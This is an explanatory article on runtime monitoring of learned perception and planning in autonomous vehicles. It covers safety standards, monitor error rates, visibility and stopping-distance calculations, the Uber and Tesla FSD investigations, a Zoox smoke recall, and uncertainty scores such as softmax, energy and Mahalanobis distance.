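# Self-diagnostics and output checks for learned perception and planning in autonomous vehicles

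## How a learned driving component can fail without reporting an error

Autonomous vehicles depend on learned components, such as object detectors and neural planners, whose behaviour comes from training on recorded data. A learned component can produce a wrong output even when every sensor, cable and processor in the vehicle is working correctly. Manufacturers and researchers therefore run monitors alongside these components. A monitor estimates whether a component's output is reliable while the vehicle is driving, and raises an alarm if it is not.

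### One frame through the driving stack

The driving stack is the chain of modules between a car's sensors and its wheels. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h along a city street when a pedestrian steps out from between two parked vans. The cameras record an image, the lidar measures distances by timing laser pulses, and the radar measures range and speed with radio waves. Satellite positioning, an inertial unit and usually a stored map locate the car itself, which engineers call the "ego vehicle".

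Object detection turns this data into a list of objects, each with a class, a position, a size and a confidence score. The pedestrian might become "person, 22 metres ahead, 3 metres to the right, 0.91". The detector is almost always a deep neural network. Tracking then links each new detection to those from earlier frames and maintains a track, which is a record of one object's estimated position and speed. Many trackers are filters that apply equations of motion and have few or no learned parts. Prediction, which is usually learned, estimates where each tracked road user will be over the next few seconds. The planner proposes a trajectory, which is a path and a speed profile for the same few seconds. Some planners are neural networks, some minimise a cost function that engineers wrote, and some do both. Control converts the trajectory into steering and braking commands, mostly with conventional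 feedback rules. The cycle repeats perhaps ten times a second.

If the detector misses a pedestrian, the tracker and predictor receive no data about that person. Every module after the detector works correctly on the incomplete list of objects, and the planner computes a smooth, legal trajectory through the spot where the person is standing.

Learned driving components can fail without reporting an error, which is why the stack is checked at several points. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a reference design in which a nominal channel computes the driving commands and a checker channel evaluates its intermediate and final outputs in parallel. A selector passes the proposed commands on, rejects them, or switches to a fallback channel that takes the car to a state of minimal risk.

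An end-to-end design removes some of the intermediate outputs that a check could read. In its pure form, a single network turns raw pixels into steering commands without producing an object list, so a check cannot compare listed objects with lidar returns. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, warns of "black box failures" in its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), although it has moved from many specialised modules to fewer, larger models. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, made a similar complaint about competitors' single end-to-end systems in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo has a commercial stake in this argument, and rivals committed to such systems evidently weigh the risk differently.

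According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company trains its model as one piece, with the parts exchanging embeddings (long lists of numbers with no fixed human meaning). The model also produces explicit objects, semantic attributes and road elements, which software can check during driving, and a separate layer validates the proposed trajectories. Neither of the two Waymo posts gives a figure for how many wrong outputs these checks catch.

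### A dead camera and a missed pedestrian

The engineering vocabulary for breakdowns comes from ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a review of faults in outward-facing sensors, gives the standard's definitions. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause an element to fail. An error is a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and the correct one. A failure is the end of an intended behaviour because a fault has manifested. The sequence is easy to follow in a dead camera: a connector breaks (the fault), the image values no longer match the scene (the error), and the camera stops working as intended (the failure).

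Conventional diagnostics are good at catching departures from a correct value or permitted range, but engineers must be able to specify that value or range before the car leaves the factory. For example, a module sends a short "heartbeat" message at a fixed interval, and a watchdog timer raises a flag if one does not arrive. Checksums detect corrupted data, and range checks catch an impossible voltage or temperature.

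When a detector misses a pedestrian, its message contains no value that a diagnostic could flag as invalid. The message arrives on time, in the right format and with a valid checksum, but it lists eleven objects when there are twelve on the street. To flag the omission, a diagnostic would need a correct list of those objects, which is what the detector is supposed to produce.

In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) identify four properties of learned perception that make its failures hard to detect. The model learns from examples, so nobody has a full specification of what it should do. Its predictions are hard to trace. It has too many possible inputs to validate completely. Neural networks are also overconfident, so a wrong output can have a high confidence score.

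Confidence scores do not reliably show whether a detection is correct, so ignoring low-scoring detections and trusting the rest does not solve the problem. Many classifiers compute these scores with a softmax function, which rescales the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to one. Ferreira and colleagues point out that this is a normalisation technique and does not measure the chance of being right. They give the example of a network that labels every pixel of a street scene after training on Cityscapes, a dataset of urban driving images with no class for dogs. When a dog crosses the road, the network can only divide the dog's pixels among the classes it has, all of which are wrong. A pedestrian the system fails to detect has no score at all.

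A learned component can also make errors on inputs similar to its training data. The best Cityscapes model in the same survey reached a mean overlap of 84.5% between predicted and true regions on test images that resembled its training data.

The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how little conventional diagnostics may record. An Uber test vehicle struck her as she walked her bicycle across a street. Fortune (2018), citing the investigators' preliminary findings, reported that radar and lidar had registered her about six seconds before impact and that the software had labelled her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. The car's automatic emergency braking was off. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car was travelling at 39 mph at impact and that the self-driving system was "operating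 normally", with "no faults or diagnostic messages".

The sensors did pick up the pedestrian in this case, though Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman cite it in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems* as a failure to detect and track her correctly. The braking arrangement matters at least as much to the outcome as any perception error. The preliminary report did not establish a probable cause. It does show that the label on an object in the car's way changed repeatedly over several seconds, and that the system's diagnostics did not flag this as a fault.

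### How two standards divide the problem

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often the situation arises and how well people can control it. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how rigorous the development must be. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) says the standard addresses random hardware faults and systematic software failures, partly by requiring diagnostic coverage. Diagnostic coverage is roughly the share of dangerous hardware faults that built-in tests detect.

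ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers cases where a detector misses a pedestrian while running as programmed. The standard defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies in the system's specification or performance. It explicitly excludes faults that fall under ISO 26262. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses the phrase "correct but inadequate function", which describes the missed pedestrian well because the detector ran exactly as programmed but did not detect the person.

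A good result under one safety standard does not show that a component meets another. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) considers a perception module classed as QM (quality management), for which ISO 26262 requires no special safety measures. Under certain conditions, such a module may still fail to identify objects on the road and create a hazard, even though all its hardware is intact.

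Among sensor problems, Possenti and colleagues place hardware damage, calibration drift and software anomalies under ISO 26262. They place rain, fog and other interference under ISO 21448, as conditions that trigger a performance limit. They add that compound faults often involve both kinds of problem. For example, a scratched lens might cause trouble only in low sun, and a manufacturer who analyses the scratch and the glare separately could miss the fault.

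ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI elements, including learned components. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies it to a model that estimates battery charge and finds ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 sufficient for that model. A system that uses cameras, lidar or radar would also need ISO 21448. That standard is about to change, since ISO's *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue* lists a second edition as an approved project. The current edition provides an argument framework and guidance, so the manufacturer still has to work out how a car might detect a wrong output on the road.

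### Where a monitor can read

Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, define a runtime monitor by three conditions: it operates outside the network, it does not modify the network, and it can observe the network's inputs, internal representations or outputs. They split the network into two functions. The first part, Φ, turns the input x into an internal representation z, and the remaining part, Ψ, turns z into the output y:

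z = Φ(x), y = Ψ(z)

A monitor computes a score from x, z or y, or from a combination, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

A monitor that reads x checks the image before the detector processes it. It works well for defective sensors, bad light and bad weather, but poorly for a new kind of object in an otherwise ordinary image. Ferreira and colleagues note that a separate team can build the monitor without changing the detector, but that this independence leaves the monitor with no information about the detector's particular weaknesses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) partly confirms an earlier claim that existing monitors of this type might do no better than random ones.

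Reading z means inspecting the activations of the network's hidden layers. One method in the 2025 survey records the range of values that each neuron took during training and flags any input that pushes a neuron outside its range. Activations have an advantage over raw images because they reflect what this particular network has learned. However, inspecting them takes computing time, and Ferreira and colleagues found no settled guidance on which layer to read.

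Monitors that check a network's outputs need no access to its internals, so they are the easiest to fit. They check the network's confidence, or whether an output is consistent with itself and with physics. They are weak at catching mistakes the network makes with high confidence. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that internal representations and observable outputs both carry information about failures, and examines whether internal access adds anything once a monitor makes good use of the outputs.

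Yatbaz and colleagues describe agreement between modules as another source of evidence. If the tracker predicts a cyclist where the detector lists nothing, at least one of them is wrong. The method works only if enough modules are right at any moment to expose the one that is wrong, and fog can degrade several at once. It also requires separate modules to compare, and their survey does not cover end-to-end systems.

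Ferreira and colleagues call a mechanism "internal" when developers train it into the network itself, as with an option to reject an input. They call a separate monitor "external" even if it reads the network's internal representations.

The evidence for these categories is weaker for driving than the number of papers suggests. Six of the sixteen methods in the 2025 survey's overview used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and only six dealt with object detection. Many also tried to detect out-of-distribution inputs, meaning sensor data unlike the training data. Ferreira and colleagues argue that this is the wrong target, because a perception model may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one. They would judge a monitor by whether it finds the model's wrong outputs, which seems right for a car.

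### Counting a monitor's mistakes

Suppose a monitor watches a detector for 1,000 frames, and the detector's output is wrong in 20 of them.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector output wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Detector output correct | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

The five wrong outputs without an alarm are the monitor's missed detections, or false negatives, and their rate is 5 in 20, or 25%. (Papers on object detectors use "missed detection" for an overlooked pedestrian, so the meaning depends on the paper.) The 49 alarms on correct outputs are false alarms, or false positives, and their rate is 49 in 980, or 5%. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because this monitor classifies 94.6% of frames correctly, while one that never raised an alarm would reach 98%.

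Both error rates depend on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more wrong outputs but produces more false alarms. Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the share of failures caught against the false alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. The table contains 20 × 980 = 19,600 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.9 would mean that the failure scores higher in 17,640 of them. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.0. But a car has to run at one threshold. Salako and Muhammad also caution that the AUROC can be misleading when one class is much rarer than the other.

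The table does not show detection delay, which is the time from the first wrong output to the first alarm. For example, the 20 wrong frames might be consecutive, lasting two seconds at ten frames a second. If the five misses come first, the alarm is half a second late, and a car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres in that time. There is no delay if the misses come last.

Such a table must be filled in carefully for a real car, because an intervention changes what happens next. Salako and Muhammad illustrate this with a synthetic log. In one entry, the car is moving at 14.8 m/s, 22.4 metres from a tracked object, with the gap closing at 7.3 m/s. The monitor intervenes, and the later review finds that it should have let the car continue. Two entries later, at 20.9 metres and the same closing speed, the monitor allows the manoeuvre when it should have intervened. A safe outcome after braking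 does not prove that the braking was necessary, so reviewers have to reconstruct the drive without it. Their answer depends on their model of how other road users would have behaved.

### Who is there when the alarm comes

How much a missed failure or a false alarm matters depends on who or what takes over. The industry uses automation levels defined by SAE International, an engineering association. At Level 2 (driver assistance), the car steers and controls its speed while a human watches the road throughout and takes over when needed. A Level 3 system drives by itself within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and speeds it was designed for, but a human must take over on request. At Level 4, no human needs to be available within that domain. A Level 5 system isn't limited to a particular domain. According to Yatbaz and colleagues, an alarm from the monitor can trigger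 a handover to the driver at Level 3 and a minimum risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop, at Level 4.

A supervising human can catch an error that no monitor flags, but only if they notice it in time. Uber's test vehicle relied on its operator to intervene but was not designed to alert her, according to the investigators' report quoted by KQED. She took hold of the steering wheel less than a second before the impact and began braking after it.

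False alarms also cause problems. At ten frames a second, the 5% rate in the table would produce an alarm on a correct output about every two seconds. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* names frequent driver takeovers as the consequence. A driverless car has nobody to take over, so the same alarms would make it slow or stop repeatedly in traffic. Its brakes and steering would also act on any undetected faulty output unless another check stopped it.

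Waymo calls the gradual improvement of a Level 2 system into a driverless one "a false summit", partly because human supervisors may resolve situations that a driverless car would have to handle itself. This is the view of a company whose competitors are trying this route, but it points to a real problem with the data. If a driver brakes before the software has visibly gone wrong, nobody can tell for certain from the log whether the software would have failed.

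## Detecting blinded or degraded sensors

Mud on a lens, low sun or fog can remove a pedestrian from the image before it reaches the detector. Detecting this loss is easier than most monitoring tasks because it only requires checking whether the sensors could have recorded what is on the street, without identifying what is there. It is still difficult enough that US regulators are investigating about 3.2 million Teslas over how well they do it.

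### Checking that the data is fresh and intact

The tests that need the least computation look for broken or stale data. Besides the heartbeats and checksums common to every module, each camera frame carries a counter and a timestamp. A counter that stops advancing shows that the camera has frozen. Two identical images in a row also show this, because electronic noise changes at least a few pixel values between real frames. Many image sensors also have a border of pixels shielded from light, which should read close to black. A lidar unit can check its laser power and the speed of its rotating parts, and a radar can measure its own background noise.

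The sensors' clocks must also be synchronized. A car at 100 km/h travels 1.4 metres in 50 milliseconds, so if the camera's timestamps are 50 milliseconds late, a parked van's positions in the camera and lidar data can differ by more than a metre.

A healthy camera that records a sharp, punctual picture of fog passes every one of these tests.

### Dirt, glare and missing lidar returns

The software has to examine the content of the image to find dirt. A soiling classifier is usually a small neural network that divides the image into tiles and labels each one as clear, blurred by water or covered. Motion helps because the scene moves across the image as the car drives, while mud stays on the same pixels. If a tile has barely changed over several seconds of driving, something is probably covering it, though plain sky can look much the same. This check doesn't work when the car is stopped. The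 software adds up the covered tiles, often giving more weight to the road ahead than to the sky, and runs a washer or limits the car's speed when the total crosses a threshold.

Simple measures of exposure and contrast can help detect a blinded or degraded camera. One is the share of pixels at their maximum value, which rises when the sun shines into the lens. Another is the difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels, which falls when fog or dust blurs fine detail. Both also give bad values in harmless scenes. A tunnel exit can briefly saturate half the image, and a snowy field has little contrast even on a clear day. Engineers therefore tend to require a bad value to persist before the monitor raises an alarm, which reduces false alarms but delays real ones. If a monitor running at ten frames a second requires 15 bad frames in a row, a car at 100 km/h travels about 42 metres before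 the alarm.

Lidar supplies its own light, so it offers a more direct test. Software can measure how many pulses return in each sweep, how strong they are, and how far away the road is still detected. In fog, droplets scatter part of each pulse back to the sensor, adding many weak returns close to the car, while fewer returns arrive from the distant road. These statistics are also ambiguous, because pulses aimed at open sky never come back and a wet road reflects much of the light away from the sensor.

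Novelty scores, which measure how unusual an image is compared with the training data, may also rise in fog. But they do not measure how far the camera can see, and a planner needs that distance to choose a speed.

### From a visibility estimate to a speed limit

In even fog, the contrast between an object and the sky behind it falls with distance according to a simple law:

C(d) = C₀ · e^(−βd)

Here C₀ is the object's contrast seen from close up, d is its distance in metres, and β describes how much light the fog removes per metre. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the original contrast remains, or about 3/β. If β is 0.03 per metre, visibility is about 100 metres.

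The detector may need more contrast than that. If it recognises a dark car only while at least one-sixth of the original contrast remains, its range in this fog is about 60 metres, and the autonomous vehicle's speed should be based on that distance.

A camera-based system can estimate β by following the lane markings from the bonnet towards the horizon and finding where they fade. If it has a stored map, it can also record how close the car gets to each known sign before the detector finds it.

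The car must be able to stop within the distance at which it can detect an obstacle. Its stopping distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t the delay before braking begins and a the deceleration. Take a stationary car in the lane, a delay of half a second and firm braking at 6 m/s². The highest speed that fits into 60 metres is 24 m/s, or 86 km/h: the car covers 12 metres during the delay and 48 metres while braking. A driverless car can apply this result directly as a speed cap. If a human has to respond to an alert first and takes 2.5 seconds, the same 60 metres allow only about 57 km/h.

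A modest error in the estimate of β can cause a collision. If β is actually 0.04, the detector reaches only 45 metres, and a car travelling at 86 km/h based on the estimate will still be doing nearly 50 km/h when it hits the obstacle.

### Why an image is weak evidence of its own quality

An image-based monitor can measure only apparent contrast, the left-hand side of the contrast equation. A faint grey shape might be a pale van nearby, a dark van far away, or a dark van at middle distance behind fog. To tell these apart, the monitor needs a reference object whose distance and true contrast are known. Lane markings can serve as the reference on a motorway, but not on an unmarked or snow-covered road. The equation also assumes that the fog is uniform. A dust cloud 150 metres ahead leaves the nearby road sharp, and a contrast measure may not distinguish the cloud from a pale hillside.

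An empty list of objects is ambiguous because it is the correct output for an empty road and the likely output for a road hidden behind dust. A camera emits no signal, so it can't use a missing echo to tell the two apart. Automatic exposure and contrast enhancement make images easier for the detector to use, but they can also hide some of the deterioration.

The monitor also uses the same sensor data as the component it checks, so one condition can make both fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For example, glare that hides a lorry from the detector may also wash out the detail that a learned glare classifier relies on, especially if the classifier's training data contained few such scenes.

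### The Tesla investigation

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 driver assistance system that relies on cameras alone. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021. During that change, the company developed a "degradation detection system" and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

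NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles. Its opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), described the problem as a failure of the system's engineering controls "to react appropriately" to poor visibility, such as fog or glare. By March 2026, investigators had redefined the problem as a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

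By then NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the person killed was a pedestrian. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before impact, or both. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and NHTSA found that in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

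The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its report of the crash on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the degradation detection system the next day. In its analysis for NHTSA, Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. This is a much weaker claim than saying the update would have prevented three crashes, and Tesla evidently expected no difference in the other six.

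On 18 March 2026 NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The opening summary, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), extends the concern to both the original and the updated detection system and adds six recent incidents for investigators to examine. NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

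NHTSA must conduct an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail. Opening one does not mean the agency has found a defect, and its later correspondence still refers to an "alleged defect". The nine crashes can't be turned into a failure rate, because NHTSA has not published how often the system gave a timely warning or how many miles drivers covered with FSD in fog and glare. The crash count is also uncertain, because Tesla described limitations in its internal data and labelling that NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

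Tesla says FSD requires drivers to pay attention and intervene if needed, which would make the degradation alert an aid to a person who is already watching. On an earnings call in April 2025, it also said that a new "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation its cameras experience in glare. This appears to mean that the network uses raw sensor readings, before conventional image processing. Raw readings can preserve detail that processing discards, but they cannot restore a pixel that the sun has already saturated. Tesla's claim is about glare, while the crashes under investigation also involve fog and airborne dust.

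### How long a warning takes

NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests on 2 July 2026. The most useful part of NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) for understanding such monitors is a demand for separate time measurements where the system hands control to the driver:

| Interval | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The obscurity comes into view | The system recognises reduced visibility |
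| Decision | The system recognises reduced visibility | It decides to stay engaged or disengage |
| Alert | The system first detects the condition | The driver receives an alert |
| Disengagement | The driver receives an alert | The system disengages |

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h when a dust cloud comes into view 150 metres ahead. The monitor takes two seconds to recognise the dust, the alert follows half a second later, and the driver needs another 2.5 seconds to start braking. By then the car has covered 139 metres and is 11 metres from the dust. If the monitor instead recognises the problem only once the car is inside the cloud and the images have deteriorated, the driver starts braking 83 metres into the dust, even if recognition is then instantaneous. A faster alert or a louder chime could recover little of that distance, because most of the loss comes from recognising the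 dust too late.

NHTSA also wants to know which conditions the system cannot recognise, and how far it can detect and classify objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare. Tesla would need the same figures to set a speed limit based on visibility. The agency concentrates on conditions that the car cannot counteract, and leaves out ordinary rain and darkness, which wipers and headlights can deal with.

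The public documents give little detail about how the detection works. In the letter, NHTSA requests the training, validation and test set sizes for two updates, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", along with the number of examples with fog, glare and dust and the classification cut-off. These questions imply that both are trained classifiers. If so, the monitor is itself learned and can miss a kind of dust that was rare in its training data.

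For each of them, the agency requests counts of true alarms, false alarms, missed detections and correct non-detections. It separately asks about every update since April 2023 that aimed to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary braking they cause, including any effect on missed detections. It is unknown whether Tesla accepted more missed or late detections in exchange for less unnecessary braking, or whether that contributed to the crashes.

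Detecting a degraded sensor promptly does not help a driver who does not notice the warning. NHTSA says that in 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its audible chime. The agency has asked Tesla for the reasons and any studies of the effect on safety. It has also requested each crashed car's record of visibility alerts, including those the system logged without showing them to the driver. These records could show whether a car detected the problem in time but gave no warning.

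The investigators are also examining what Tesla told drivers in advance. They list 15 public statements and ask whether each is accurate. In one, the company's account on X said "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes these statements has less reason to take over when visibility drops.

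Tesla asked for more time on eight of the requests, including those on false detections, driver alerts and the details of each crash. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for those eight to 23 September but kept the 12 August deadline for the answers on the time intervals. Neither Tesla's answers nor a recall decision appears to have become public since. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), an article about a crash on 13 October, still describes the investigation in the present tense.

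### What radar and lidar add

Automotive radar uses wavelengths of about four millimetres, far larger than a fog droplet or smoke particle, so fog and smoke weaken its signal very little. Radar also measures distance and closing speed directly. If it detects a solid object 70 metres ahead and the camera image shows nothing there, the mismatch is evidence that the camera may be blinded, which would be hard to detect from the image alone. Comparing sensors also creates problems, including how to decide which sensor is wrong.

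Radar locates objects less precisely from side to side than a camera or lidar does, and a pedestrian reflects much less of its signal than a car does. Bridges, signs and manhole covers return strong stationary echoes, and software that suppresses these to avoid needless braking can also suppress the echo from a stopped car. Wet snow on the radar's cover can block it. Radar also cannot read lane markings or traffic lights, so a car whose cameras have failed can use it to avoid some collisions but not to drive normally.

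Lidar gives much finer shapes than radar and works in darkness, but fog weakens its light on the way out and again on the way back. In the fog of the earlier example, a target 60 metres away returns less than 3% of the power it would return in clear air. Lidar is therefore better at detecting that visibility has fallen than at restoring the lost view.

When radar or lidar contradicts a camera, the disagreement can be evidence that the camera has stopped working properly. Musk has defended the camera-only design by arguing that radar and lidar make a car less safe, because the software has to choose between sensors that contradict each other. This is a real difficulty for a planner, which needs one account of the road, but removing radar also removed an independent check on the cameras.

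NHTSA is pursuing this point through an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the company handed over earlier in the investigation. The agency considers it particularly relevant to the design of the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. The document's contents are not public and may not support what its title suggests.

Software can fail to recognise degraded sensing even when a vehicle carries several kinds of sensor. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, fits its vehicles with lidar, radar, and both thermal and ordinary cameras. On 20 June 2026, one of them, with nobody aboard, met heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene, which firefighters had not yet closed off with cones. The vehicle drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote operator then guided it as it reversed. Zoox gave this account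 in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which covers all 105 vehicles running the affected software. No one was hurt, and Zoox found no similar events.

Zoox declared a defect in its software, which in certain situations "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". NHTSA (2026), in its acknowledgement of the recall, adds that the vehicle may enter an area of low visibility as a result. Zoox left the field for the cause blank, so it is unclear whether the sensors failed to register the smoke or the software failed to treat it as a reason to stop. Developers of lidar-equipped cars often filter out returns from exhaust and steam, because braking for every plume would be dangerous in traffic. Such a filter could also discard smoke, but the recall report does not show that this happened.

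The risk extends beyond the vehicle itself. The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) quotes a letter in which NHTSA's head told autonomous vehicle companies that the agency had documented multiple cases of robotaxis driving into active emergency scenes. In the days before 15 July, Zoox tightened its operational measures for keeping vehicles away from active fires, which work only if someone tells the company where the fires are. On 15 July, it released new software to its fleet, which it described as improving an existing ability to detect smoke.

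## Scoring unfamiliar inputs and uncertain predictions

A working camera can take a sharp picture of a horse in the road and pass every sensor test, but a detector with no class for animals cannot label the horse correctly. A novelty score can flag the picture, or the network's internal representation of it, as unlike the training data. An uncertainty score measures how weakly a network favours its answer, or how much the answer varies when slightly different networks process the same input.

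### Softmax confidence, calibration and energy

The cheapest uncertainty score is the confidence that a classifier already produces. Its last layer outputs one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits f₁ to f_K into confidences:

p_k = e^(f_k) / Σⱼ e^(f_j)

A monitor can raise an alarm when the highest class confidence is low. It can also use the entropy of the class confidences p_k, −Σ p_k log p_k, which is zero when one class has all the confidence and highest when every class has an equal share. Each score takes only a few operations per object to compute.

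A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that 90% of the predictions with confidence 0.9 are correct. To test this, engineers sort held-out predictions into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. If a bin has an average confidence of 0.90 but only 82% of its predictions are right, its gap is 0.08. A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax and does not change which class scores highest. Engineers choose T on held-out data, and a value above 1 lowers the top scores of an overconfident network.

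Calibration holds only on average, over data like the held-out set, so a detector calibrated on clear days may be badly overconfident in snow. Even with perfect calibration, one in ten predictions made at a confidence of 0.9 is wrong, and nothing marks which one. Conformal prediction, which turns confidence scores into statistical guarantees, also assumes in its basic form that new data resemble the calibration data.

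The energy score uses the same logits but keeps their overall size, which softmax discards:

E(x) = −T · log Σ_k e^(f_k / T)

A familiar object usually produces at least one large logit and therefore a low energy, so the monitor raises an alarm when the energy is high. The extra computation is negligible. The monitor misses an unfamiliar object that also produces a large logit.

### A confident answer about a horse

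Distance scores use the features z in one of the network's hidden layers. Engineers compute the average feature vector μ_k of each class in the training data, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the features spread around those averages. The Mahalanobis score is the squared distance to the nearest class, measured in units of that spread:

M(x) = min_k (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

A hypothetical network has two features and three classes. The first feature, z₁, responds to bulk and the second, z₂, to legs. Cars average (2, 0), pedestrians (0, 2) and traffic cones (−2, 0), and each feature varies independently around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. The logits are 2z₁ for cars, 2z₂ for pedestrians and −2z₁ for cones. A horse is bulky and has legs, so it activates both features strongly.

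| | Ordinary car | Horse |
|---|---|---|
| Features (z₁, z₂) | (2.5, 0.5) | (5, 3) |
| Logits for car, pedestrian, cone | 5, 1, −5 | 10, 6, −10 |
| Softmax confidence in "car" | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Energy at T = 1 | −5.02 | −10.02 |
| Squared distance to nearest class | 0.5 | 18 |

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and "car" leads "pedestrian" by 4 in both columns, so the network is equally confident about the car and the horse. Temperature scaling with T = 2 lowers both confidences to about 0.88, so they are still equal. The energy score does worse, because the horse's larger logits make it look more familiar than the car. The distance score separates them easily, because the horse's squared distance from the car average is 18, and only 1% of cars lie beyond 9.2 if the features follow a normal distribution.

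The distance score can also fail. A large crate whose features land near (2, 0) would pass as an ordinary car. A car with bicycles on its roof might land far from the average and cause a false alarm, even though "car" is the right label. With 500 features, the calculation takes about 250,000 multiplications per class, compared with billions in a typical detector. Estimating Σ is harder, especially for classes with few training examples.

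In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, adding hidden features to trained failure predictors that already used the model's outputs gave no statistically clear improvement.

### Density, reconstruction and disagreement

A density model is a second model that learns how probable different images or features are in the training data. Its novelty score is −log p(x), and computing it usually requires running another network. On raw images, this score often depends more on texture and smoothness than on content. Density models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles have assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, which were absent from their training data, than to photographs like those they were trained on. A smooth, featureless obstacle could likewise receive a high probability, and therefore a low novelty score.

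An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. If developers train it only on normal driving, it should rebuild familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the average squared difference between the original image x and the rebuilt image x′, over its width W, height H and C colour channels:

e(x) = (1 / WHC) · Σ (x − x′)²

Averaging the error over the whole image hides small objects. If an unknown object covers 0.5% of the image and its error is ten times the usual value, the score rises by only 4.5%. Heavy snow is much easier to detect because it changes pixels all over the image.

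An ensemble measures disagreement. Developers train N copies of a network from different random starting weights and run all of them on each image. For a network that outputs a steering angle y, the score is the variance of the N answers around their mean ȳ:

σ² = (1 / N) · Σₙ (yₙ − ȳ)²

Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with a single network, run repeatedly with a different random selection of neurons switched off each time. Both methods need one pass through a network for every answer, and an ensemble must also hold every network's weights in memory. Their common weakness is that all the answers depend on the same training data, so five networks trained without images of horses may all label a horse as a car.

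### SelfOracle and its threshold

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) introduced SelfOracle, a reconstruction monitor that later researchers still use as a baseline. It ran alongside three networks that steered a simulated car from camera images. The researchers trained autoencoders on 124,638 images of normal driving, collected over ten laps on each of three tracks in the simulator's default sunny conditions.

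They then had to choose a threshold. Normal driving produces few large reconstruction errors, so counting the errors above a high threshold gives an unreliable estimate of the false alarm rate. Stocco and colleagues instead fitted a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the errors. They chose an acceptable false alarm rate ε and set the threshold θ so that a fraction ε of the fitted curve lay above it:

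θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

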